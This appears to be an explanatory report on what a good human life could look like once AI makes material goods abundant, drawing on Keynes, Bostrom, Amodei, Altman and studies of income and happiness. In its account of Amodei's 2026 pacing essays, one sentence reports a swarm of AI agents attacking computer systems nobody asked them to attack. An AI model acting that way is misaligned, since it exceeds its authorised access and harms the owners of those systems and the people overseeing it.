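# What a good human future could contain after AI makes material goods abundant

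## What the question is and the terms it needs

If artificial intelligence (AI) supplied everything that people now have to work to produce, what would still make a human life go well or badly? Philosophers and economists have written about this question for a long time, and the heads of AI companies have recently joined them. They use several terms loosely, so these need to be defined at the start.

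Material abundance means that the goods and services machines can mass-produce are cheap enough for everyone to have plenty. This includes bread, bicycles and legal advice, but not seafront houses, because coastline is limited. "Post-scarcity" is a more ambitious popular term. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek connects its popularity in Silicon Valley with science fiction such as *Star Trek*, and he is wary of it. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, which means that people have to choose between uses. A hundred million dollars spent on training an AI system, for example, cannot also be spent on relieving hunger. Korinek expects this kind of scarcity to remain permanently, however much output grows.

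A utopia is an imagined society much better than the present one, though not necessarily perfect. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), a proposal to simulate alternative political and economic systems on computers, uses the word in much the same way. Flourishing means having a life that goes well as a whole, in health, relationships, meaning and character as well as pleasure.

### Keynes's two forecasts

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the British economist John Maynard Keynes and his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. Keynes gave it as a talk to small societies in 1928 and published it in October 1930, during a slump, when readers had little reason to expect abundance.

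One of Keynes's two forecasts for a century ahead was that the standard of life in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, assuming no important wars and no important growth in population. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Keynes thought that technical efficiency was already rising by more than 1 per cent a year, and he supposed that capital might grow by 2 per cent.

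Keynes's other forecast, a fifteen-hour working week, did not follow mathematically from the income figure. He thought three hours a day would satisfy "the old Adam in most of us", the ingrained need for some work, and that people would share out what little work was left.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, checked both forecasts against British records. Real GDP per person (output divided by population, adjusted for inflation) was 5.15 times as high in 2011 as in 1931. It grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, the top of Keynes's range, despite a world war, which he had assumed would not happen. The average man's working hours fell only from 2,500 a year in 1931 to 1,840 in 2011, whereas a fifteen-hour week would have meant 780.

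Economists have offered several reasons why working hours have not fallen further. A higher wage makes time off easier to afford, but each hour off also costs more in lost pay. New products create new wants, and people spend to keep up with their neighbours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) instead emphasises distribution, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That fits badly with Crafts's figures for British men, whose hours fell by a further tenth between 1981 and 2011. Also, by 2014 highly educated men did slightly more paid work than men with little education, whereas forty years earlier they had done less.

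Crafts adds a reason that earlier writers had not stressed, that people now live long enough to retire and must earn the money for it beforehand. A man of twenty could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and household work together rose by 58 per cent. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have projected 53 per cent if he had assumed the gains in life expectancy that demographers of the 1930s forecast. Leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, because men took on more of the housework. All this concerns men in one country, the housework figure for 1931 is an educated guess, and Keynes never made a lifetime forecast. So the comparison is better evidence of where the free time went than of how well Keynes foresaw it, and more than two thirds of the gain went to the retired.

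Where it went matters for the claim in Keynes's essay that has outlasted both numbers. He held that the permanent problem of the human race would be how to use freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well", rather than the struggle for subsistence. He feared a general nervous breakdown at the start. His evidence was the bored wives of prosperous men and the idle rich, most of whom, he thought, had failed to use their freedom well.

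Retirees are a better test than Keynes's acquaintances, since millions of ordinary people now have an income and no job. British surveys from 2011 to 2015, which Crafts cites, put average life satisfaction at 7.8 out of 10 at age 65 and 7.7 at 85, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But a retired bus driver has forty years of work behind her and friends who have also retired. These surveys cannot show whether a 25-year-old with an income and no job would do as well.

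Keynes treated material abundance as a matter for his grandchildren's generation, but two papers from August 2026 treat it as something to prepare for. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns that AI may erode the kinds of office work that gave the middle classes esteem and identity, and proposes measures of flourishing partly as a way to see and govern what replaces them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) offers criteria to firms, investors and governments for a time after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work). It does not predict when AGI will come or claim that today's AI has ended scarcity. This report's question is conditional, and does not assume that such AI will arrive or that it will be safe.

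### One Tuesday in five utopias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the supposition in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines that people develop superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) safely and use it well, and he asks what they would then do all day. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he said the book sets aside the problems of getting there, although he thinks those problems deserve most of the attention.

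Bostrom distinguishes several conditions that the word "utopia" can describe. Daniel Smith's review, *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, lists five: a utopia of government and culture, and post-scarcity, post-work, post-instrumental and "plastic" utopias. An invented example helps to distinguish them. Ruth is 44 and works on the front desk of a dental surgery in Leeds. On a typical workday she brushes her teeth, catches a late bus, worries about the rent on the way, and spends eight hours on bookings and complaints. Afterwards she goes to the gym, helps her nine-year-old with fractions, and spends half an hour on a Spanish course before bed.

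In a utopia of government and culture, scarcity and sickness remain, but society handles them better. The bus comes on time, the rent is fair, and a manager cannot dismiss a worker for falling ill. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, uses Bostrom's word "shallow" for such utopias.

Post-scarcity removes the worry about rent, because food, heating and a decent flat cost next to nothing. Somebody still has to work to put the plenty to use, so Ruth still goes to the desk, perhaps for Keynes's fifteen hours a week. By some standards, much of Europe is already post-scarcity. Anthony Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, compares the modern refrigerator with the Land of Cockaigne, a medieval peasants' paradise where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Writers differ on where post-scarcity ends and post-work begins. The Economist's *If AI advances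 mean machines can do the work* applies "post-scarcity" to a world in which technology does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, which is already post-work on Smith's list.

A post-work society is one in which nobody needs a job to live well. Machines do Ruth's work at the front desk, and she gets an income some other way. This differs from the leisure Keynes had in mind because she may have no choice about it. Bostrom remarked on Clearer Thinking that people have so far spent most of their gains on consumption rather than leisure ("greed has triumphed over sloth"), but wanting more goods keeps people employed only while someone will pay for their labour. If AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply, hardly anyone will. Ruth is now free from nine to five, but she still has plenty to do outside those hours, because she has to brush her teeth, exercise to keep her muscles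 strong and study to learn Spanish.

In the post-instrumental condition, those chores disappear too, because no practical purpose requires human effort. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in his review *Deep Utopia*, reports Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, and brain editing that adds a skill without study. With these, Ruth could be fit and fluent without exercising or studying. The fractions lesson is harder to give up, but Bostrom includes it too. In a passage Cuthbertson quotes, he suggests that a parent who insisted on doing the job unaided might be slightly harming the child. Bostrom calls the loss of one's job shallow redundancy and the loss of every practical use deep redundancy. He considers shallow redundancy much the easier problem, and most of his book is about whether purpose could survive deep redundancy.

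In a plastic utopia, Ruth can also change her own body, moods and wants. If an empty Tuesday bores her, she can become someone who likes empty Tuesdays. Arena Magazine's *A solved world* objects that people in such a world would want to change themselves, so a future in which humans keep their present biology and desires is a fantasy. If that is right, it is hard to ask what would be good for Ruth, because it is unclear how much of her would remain to benefit.

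Even full plasticity has limits. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) points, as Bostrom does, to positional goods, such as first place in a race, whose worth to their owner depends on others having less of them. Keynes had made a similar distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they can satisfy only by being superior to others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs but might never satisfy their relative ones.

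A society might not pass through these conditions in Smith's order. For example, a country could automate all its work under a government that Ruth would do anything to escape.

### What is left when the results come free

As Ruth moves through these worlds, she has fewer and fewer reasons to do one thing for the sake of another. Philosophers say that a thing has instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. For most people, toothbrushing has only instrumental value. Many activities have both, and people rarely need to separate them in ordinary life. The fractions lesson teaches a boy fractions, and it is also half an hour in his company. One way to separate the two kinds of value is to imagine getting the result by other means and ask what would be missing.

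In a post-instrumental world, people would face that question about almost everything they do. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape, and left open what would happen to those parts without it. Keynes worried instead about people who never arrive at anything they value for itself. His "purposive" man does not love his cat, only the cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. Keynes hoped that abundance would cure people of this and that they would "once more value ends above means".

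That leaves open which ends are worth having. A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families, which disagree more about life under abundance than about ordinary life.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure makes a life better for the person living it and only pain makes it worse. On this view, material abundance matters only to the extent that people enjoy it, and a plastic utopia would nearly solve the whole problem, since Ruth could set her mood directly. Bostrom takes hedonism more seriously than many readers will, and said in the same interview that raw pleasure might ultimately be the most important single thing.

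The best-known objection is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine stimulates the brain to give a person any experiences she wants. Nozick argued that if people have reason to prefer real life, something besides pleasure must matter to them. Bostrom suspects that people who look down on artificial bliss might easily change their minds after trying it. They might, but someone who has just felt intense pleasure seems a poor judge of whether pleasure is enough.

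Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants or, in more careful versions, what she would want if she knew the facts. Abundance would satisfy many desires, but not all of them. In Bostrom's example, two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world cannot both have it, however much the economy grows. If Ruth wants to be needed at the surgery, automation frustrates that desire too. In a plastic utopia, she could edit herself to want exactly what she already has, and on the simple version of the theory her life would then be perfect. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say which desires count, which is hard to do without appealing to some standard other than desire.

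Objective-list theorists accept such a standard. They hold that certain things, commonly including friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Abundance would affect these goods differently, so there is no single verdict on it. Health should gain enormously. Knowledge gains too, provided that Spanish from a brain edit is worth as much as Spanish from two winters of evening study. People in a post-work society would have time for friendship, though some friendships may also depend on people being useful to each other. Achievement is most at risk, once a machine can do the same thing better in a second.

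Critics of these theories ask why some items belong on the list and others do not, and how achievement could be good for a person who does not care about it. Flourishing is also a list of this kind, one that includes pleasure, so anyone who uses the word needs to answer both questions.

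## What recent visions of life after AI promise

Bostrom's thought experiment didn't have to specify when its future would arrive or who would build it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI are trying to build a similar future, and both have published accounts of how good it could be. Someone like Ruth might read them to find out what could happen to her health, her son's schooling, her friendships, her job and her government.

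In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a world with advanced AI "if everything goes right". He had put off writing it for years because he thought that effort could change the risks more than the benefits, that an AI company praising AI sounds like propaganda, and that too much writing on the subject reads like prophecy or science fiction. He wrote it anyway because he believed people needed hope as well as fear.

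### A country of geniuses

Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate jobs or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

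In 2024 he thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

Amodei thinks that how much a country of geniuses could achieve depends on what else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells grow at their own pace however clever the biologist is. Some questions need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. People change their laws and habits slowly, and physics makes some things impossible. He therefore rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days. But he expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time, so he also rejects the idea that they would leave it with little to add.

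### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, is most confident about medicine. His best-known claim is that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years.

He reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, better microscopes and genome sequencing. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of laboratory time, since the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. If millions of brilliant AI researchers made such discoveries ten times as often, a decade would bring as many as a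 century would at the current rate.

Amodei does not predict a century's progress in one year, because some experiments can't begin until others have produced results. He does not expect clinical trials to prevent the progress he forecasts. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the highly effective mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

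The inference from more talent to faster discovery is doubtful. People looking back at CRISPR see the neglected clue that paid off, but not the thousands of others that would have led nowhere. An AI biologist would have to test many of those too, and its experiments could run no faster than living cells grow and react.

Amodei writes that in the compressed century, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and cure most genetic ones. They could prevent Alzheimer's disease, though perhaps not reverse it. Cancer deaths and new cases could each fall by 95 per cent or more. People could control their own weight, appearance and reproduction, and live to about 150. He says he used no rigorous method and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

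Still, Amodei gives numbers that a reader can check. He points out that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that rate they would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years and 87 per cent in a hundred, so achieving a century of such progress sooner would still fall short of 95 per cent. The past trend gives less support to the claim about lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died. That gain cannot be repeated, so living to 150 would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei concedes this difference but still trusts the trend, adding that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. He also notes that nobody could confirm within ten years that people now live to 150.

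Amodei's hopes for the mind have less support. He guesses that the same speed-up would cure most mental illness, though he says he is no expert on psychiatric disease. It might also help with ordinary bad temper, drowsiness and anxiety, and give people more of the moments of love, beauty or meditative peace that are now rare. That would be a modest version of Bostrom's plastic utopia. Amodei also imagines an "AI coach" that studies how a person deals with others and helps her improve.

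### Where the detail runs out

Amodei says he is less confident outside medicine, because economies depend on what people will agree to do and corruption can defeat a good plan. He hopes about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from the $2,000 he gives for the region, 20 per cent a year yields about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure comes near China's level. Neither figure allows for population growth.

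He also worries about people who refuse the new technologies and fall further and further behind. He thinks forcing them would be wrong, and hopes most will eventually adopt the technologies, as most people have with earlier inventions.

Amodei sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy or peace, because propagandists and secret police can use it as readily as doctors can. He therefore wants democracies to gain a lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that support them. Within democracies, AI might help courts treat similar cases alike, and an AI assistant might make sure that every citizen gets whatever the law entitles her to. Ruth could picture using that assistant on her Tuesday, unlike most of what the essay describes. Amodei calls these ideas somewhat vague and perhaps "unrealistically utopian".

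Amodei discusses work and meaning last, in much less detail than biology, and attributes the brevity to "a lack of clear answers". He argues that a task need not lose its meaning because an AI could do it better, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. But he does not describe how those relationships would change. He mentions education only briefly, as one of several things that should strengthen democracy.

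Amodei finds income a harder problem than meaning. Once AI becomes cheap and good enough to do nearly everything, he expects the present economic system to stop making sense. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be a small part of what replaces it. Or AI systems might run a capitalist economy and give people resources based on some judgement, derived from human values, of what deserves reward. Political philosophies could differ over what "deserves" means, and Amodei does not pursue the question. Ruth's son could learn from the essay how far cancer might decline by the time he grows up, but not how he would earn a living or spend his days.

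### What Amodei changed in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about AI's dangers. He kept his definition of powerful AI and his hope of a century's progress in a decade, but he was much gloomier about work.

In 2024 Amodei relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Amodei thought this would keep people in work for a while even after powerful AI arrived, especially in physical jobs. By 2026 he doubted that the principle would help much if AI became thousands of times more productive than people, since the effort of dealing with a human worker could then outweigh what the worker adds. He also expected AI to speed up the development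 of robots, so physical jobs would protect workers only for a little while.

Amodei predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A displaced farmhand could move to a factory, but a trainee lawyer whose job disappears may find that AI has also taken similar jobs in finance and consulting. Amodei fears that people of lower intellectual ability could become an underclass with very low wages or no work. He regards his remedies as ways to buy time. They include progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies, and large gifts from the rich. He also suggests that firms might keep paying employees long after their work has stopped producing economic value.

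The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is fair for the long run, since Amodei had already written in 2024 that human labour would eventually lose its value. But the essay mostly left out his earlier reassurance about the years before that.

In the later essay, Amodei also sees dangers in two other parts of the hopeful picture. He describes a sinister version of the 2024 AI coach, which watches a person's every move and tells her what to do and say. He thinks she might have a good life by some measures, but without freedom or pride in anything she had done. He also worries about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be $600 billion today, and Amodei puts Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion before most of AI's economic effects have arrived.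 He argues that democracy depends partly on the economy being unable to run without its people, and that AI could remove that leverage.

His view of the pace of development changed more sharply. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He repeated the promise of cures for most major diseases in "the next 5–10 years", but now counted from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. A slowdown would delay those cures, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, feels the seriousness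 of that delay. He still thinks an extra year or two for safety research would be worth it.

In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic's own first step was a small commitment, which the mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving later models. Häggström had already compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down a little. If he is right about the danger, the good future Amodei describes may never arrive, even if his predictions about biology are accurate.

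### Altman's 2030s

Sam Altman expects less upheaval in everyday life. In his 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. But he thought life in that decade might not be wildly different in the ways that matter most. People would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

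The predictions he dated are about the technology. He expected systems that reach new insights in 2026, and said that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Zvi, replying to the post in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called the robot prediction bold but noted that much depends on the word "may" and on which tasks count.

Altman is fairly cheerful about work. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects people to find new things to do and to want. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think that many people today have fake jobs and are only amusing themselves. The farmer would probably think this of Ruth's job at the front desk, though Ruth would disagree. Amodei had made a similar argument about hunter-gatherers, who might have thought a life without hunting had no purpose. Both examples suggest that people are bad at imagining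 what their descendants will care about, but they do not show that anyone will pay for it. In the world Altman describes, a machine could take Ruth's bookings for about the price of the electricity.

Altman answers that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care much about machines. If so, customers may go on paying for a human waiter, nurse or musician. Amodei disagrees with him most directly on this point. He doubts that a human touch will save most jobs, and says many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, thought that Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors and nurses. Her opinion is weak evidence, since her brother's company makes Claude, but researchers can study what people prefer and pay for when they can choose between a human and an AI.

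Altman expects a richer society to consider policies it could never afford before, but he doesn't say which. He also doesn't discuss education or name any disease that AI will cure. He proposes first making sure that AI systems do what people collectively want over the long term, then making superintelligence cheap and keeping any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society decides, and he wants the discussion of those limits to start soon.

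### A workshop instead of a founder

Amodei hoped that specialists in biology, economics and international relations would one day write a better version of his essay. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to involve more people, a workshop where participants from several sectors and disciplines imagined desirable futures and AI's part in them, then worked out what actions and research might lead there.

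The workshop focused on openness in AI, which roughly means letting outsiders use, study, change and share a system. Smith and colleagues chose this method because they think a few large technology firms have too much influence over which futures people can imagine. A firm can exert this influence by defining what counts as "open", by owning the computers that everyone else needs, or by building its own values into a model. As an example of the last, they cite users' reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek will not talk about Tiananmen Square.

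The participants disagreed when they turned their aspirations into actions. Some valued openness in itself, others as a means to something else. They differed over whether releasing more models is enough if most people lack the computing power to use them, and over whether openness should be compulsory or conditional. It was also unclear how much openness achieves without good rules about use. Amodei and Altman both want the benefits of AI to reach everyone, and people asked to carry that out would probably disagree in similar ways.

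The workshop still fell short of consulting the public. Smith and colleagues describe the participants as leaders in their fields, and 18 of the paper's 23 authors list an address in the United States.

### Platitudes and sales pitches

Critics often complain that the executives' visions are empty. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says bluntly that many of Altman's statements sound like "pitches", and that even the sincere ones often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel. It also describes *The Gentle Singularity* as claiming that AI is all upside. That is unfair, because Altman mentions lost jobs, unsolved safety problems and the harm that a small fault could do when hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

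We can test the charge that these visions are empty by checking them for platitudes, which are statements that hardly anyone would deny and that no event could prove wrong, such as "People will still love their families." The prediction "Cancer deaths will fall by 95 per cent" is not a platitude, because they might fall by only 30 per cent. The table shows what each man wrote on the subjects Ruth might ask about.

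| Subject | Amodei, 2024 | Amodei, January 2026 | Altman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Most cancer gone, Alzheimer's prevented and a lifespan of 150, within 5–10 years of powerful AI | Perhaps a century of medical progress in a few years, with a risk that attempts to enhance people make them unstable | Cures, with no disease or date |
| Education | A passing mention, as a support for democracy | Changing degree subject may not protect students, because AI threatens several professions at once | Nothing |
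| Relationships | The main source of meaning, with no account of how they would change | Worries about addiction to AI and romance with it | People still love their families and care more about each other than about machines |
| Work | People keep an economic role for a time, then society needs a new system | AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1–5 years | Whole classes of jobs disappear and people find new things to do |
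| Government | Democracies lead in AI, which also helps courts and public services | Progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies | Society sets broad limits on AI and considers new policies, which he does not name |

By this test, the complaint holds for most of what either man hopes for in education and relationships, but not for Amodei's claims about medicine and office jobs, which events could refute. Amodei's most specific statements about work and relationships are warnings, so a reader learns more about what might go wrong than about what a good version would look like.

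In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi raises a different objection, that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. This is true of the short openings to Amodei's 2026 essays, but not of his 2024 essay, where he defends the speed-up in biology step by step, whether or not each step is correct.

Both men also sell AI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft registration with American regulators, an early step towards selling shares to the public. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing for that sale. Alberto prefers to take the essay at face value and look for flaws in its argument. That is sensible, because Amodei's financial interest doesn't make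 what he says about cancer wrong.

It also helps to notice which claims go against their author's interests. Amodei supports higher taxes on fortunes like his own, which would cost him a good deal. His forecast of mass job losses is also an estimate of the market for AI labour, though it sounds like a confession. In a footnote to his January essay, he values all human labour at $60 trillion a year and calculates that a company supplying a quarter of it at a fifth of the human price would take in $3 trillion.

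## What more wealth adds to a life and what it does not

Amodei and Altman both expect AI to make people far richer. A long-standing reply is that people could become far richer and still lack much of what they want from life. It has three premises:

1. Machines cannot turn out some goods in quantity, however good the machines become.
2. As people get richer, each extra dollar adds less to their well-being.
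3. Some parts of flourishing, such as friendship and a sense of purpose, hardly depend on income.

If all these claims are true, a society could reach material abundance and leave its members only a little better off. The premise about scarce goods is hard to deny. The evidence about income is good, but it comes from people who have much less money than AI might bring. The claim about friendship and purpose is the weakest, because much of its support comes from comparing countries that differ in many other ways.

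### One plot by the lake

In his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of positional goods, which economic growth cannot deliver to everyone at once. Some are limited by rank, like first place in a race, and others by crowding. A house on a quiet lake is less pleasant once forty others stand around the shore, even if its owner has no wish to outdo anyone.

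Suppose ten families each have an income of $60,000 a year, and all of them want the only building plot on a lake. One family would pay up to five years' income for it, another up to four, and the rest less. At an auction, the first family wins by bidding a little over $240,000. Now suppose AI raises every family's income a hundredfold, to $6 million. If each family would still pay the same number of years' income, the plot sells for a little over $24 million, the same family gets it, and the other nine still go without. The price might rise further, because families who spend almost nothing on food and heating can bid more of their income.

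Machines could dig a second lake or simulate one. That would satisfy a family that wants water and quiet, but not one that wants the original lake because a grandfather fished there or because nobody else can have it. People can also invent more contests. Only one resident of a town can be the richest, but others can be the best baker or the fastest swimmer, and few people care about winning everything.

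So some scarcity would remain, but how much it would matter depends on how much people care about their position. *Income and Well-Being* (Yu and Chen, 2016) used data on 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties to separate the effects of absolute income from those of relative income, meaning income compared with that of others nearby. Higher income of either kind was associated with less negative emotion, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive emotion. If that holds elsewhere, making everyone a hundred times richer would relieve a lot of worry but add little joy. However, the study covers only one country, and the counties differed in more than income.

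### What a doubling of income buys

In 1974, Richard Easterlin pointed out that average happiness in the United States had not risen with the country's income since the Second World War, even though richer people within a country tend to be happier than poorer ones. Economists have argued about this ever since. One explanation, which *The Money Buffer Effect in China* mentions, is social comparison. A raise does less for people's happiness when their neighbours get one too.

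In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed that the puzzle existed. Using data from more countries and years, they found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, with no level of income at which the gains stopped. Easterlin replied that the link disappears over periods long enough to even out booms and recessions. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because people who rated their happiness at 7 out of 10 in 1960 may not have meant the same thing as people who give that rating today.

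Researchers have made more progress in studying individuals. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 American survey responses and reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at about $75,000 a year. That much-quoted figure was the midpoint of an income bracket running from $60,000 to $90,000. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their smartphones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected about 1.7 million reports.

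The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the smartphone reports and found that the plateau exists only among unhappy people. They compared how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income below and above $100,000. At the 15th percentile of happiness among people with similar incomes, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, it was steeper above $100,000 than below.

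Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had felt enjoyment for much of the previous day. Most people with good incomes said yes to nearly all of them, so the survey in effect measured unhappiness and could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that above $100,000 the remaining miseries may be ones that money does not relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. AI might still relieve some of this misery, for example by helping to develop a better drug for depression, even if more income does not.

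When happiness rises with the logarithm of income, multiplying income by a given number always adds the same amount of happiness. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. As a formula,

gain in happiness = *b* × ln(new income ÷ old income),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a number estimated from the data. In the smartphone data, median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differs by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The higher income is 16.7 times the lower, and ln(16.7) is 2.81, so *b* is roughly 1.78. A doubling of income therefore goes with 1.78 × 0.69, or about 1.2 points. A hundredfold rise would go with 1.78 × 4.61, or about 8.2 points.

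The same formula shows why extra dollars matter less to the rich. Another $10,000 a year doubles an income of $10,000 and is associated with a gain of 1.2 points. For someone with an income of $100,000, it is associated with a gain of less than 0.2 points.

The correlation between income and average happiness in the data is only 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match, but most circumstances have small effects on mood. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as the difference between a weekday and a weekend, twice as much as being married, and less than a third as much as a headache.

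The figure for a doubling of income is well within the range of the data, but the figure for a hundredfold rise is a guess. Such a rise would take a household from $60,000 to $6 million a year, and the comparison behind the figure stops at $250,000. The guess could be too low, because rich people today can buy only what is already on sale, which does not include a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It could also be too high, because the data compare people with different incomes at the same time. They cannot show what happens when everyone gets richer together, which was the question Easterlin asked.

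Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object even to the smaller figure, because the joint paper treats a comparison between people as if it showed what more money does for a person. That reading requires income to cause the difference, and people to keep roughly the same happiness rank whatever they earn. If, for example, the unhappiest people on $30,000 are in debt and the unhappiest on $200,000 are getting divorced, we can learn little from the gap between them about what a raise would do for either group. Killingsworth and colleagues do say that they are "simply describing cross-sectional associations", though some of their own sentences suggest a causal claim.

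### Lottery winners and a cash trial

A better test is to see what changes when people receive money at random, as they do in lotteries. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 players from three Swedish lotteries between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and compared people whose prizes differed only by luck. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets that month. The letter inviting people to take part did not mention lotteries, so few would have guessed the reason for the questions about their happiness.

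Among Swedish lottery winners, an after-tax prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. One standard deviation was 1.93 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so the gain was about 0.07 of a point. A prize of $400,000 would add nearly 0.3 of a point if the effect grew in proportion. The effect is modest, but it showed no sign of fading over the years. Earlier research had found that Swedish winners spent their money slowly and cut their working hours only a little.

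The gains in happiness and mental health were less than half as large and could have been zero. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the prizes into yearly incomes to compare their effects with the usual gap in well-being between richer and poorer people. The effect on life satisfaction was about what that gap would suggest, but the effect on happiness and mental health was about a third of what it would suggest. If the American smartphone reports overstate the effect of income to the same degree, doubling a person's income would add about 0.4 of a point instead of 1.2.

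Some of these winners received something close to a guaranteed income, a monthly payment of $1,400 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years. The effects were similar to those of a lump sum. However, a winner also moves up relative to her neighbours, who have won nothing. If AI enriched everybody, she would get the money without moving up relative to them.

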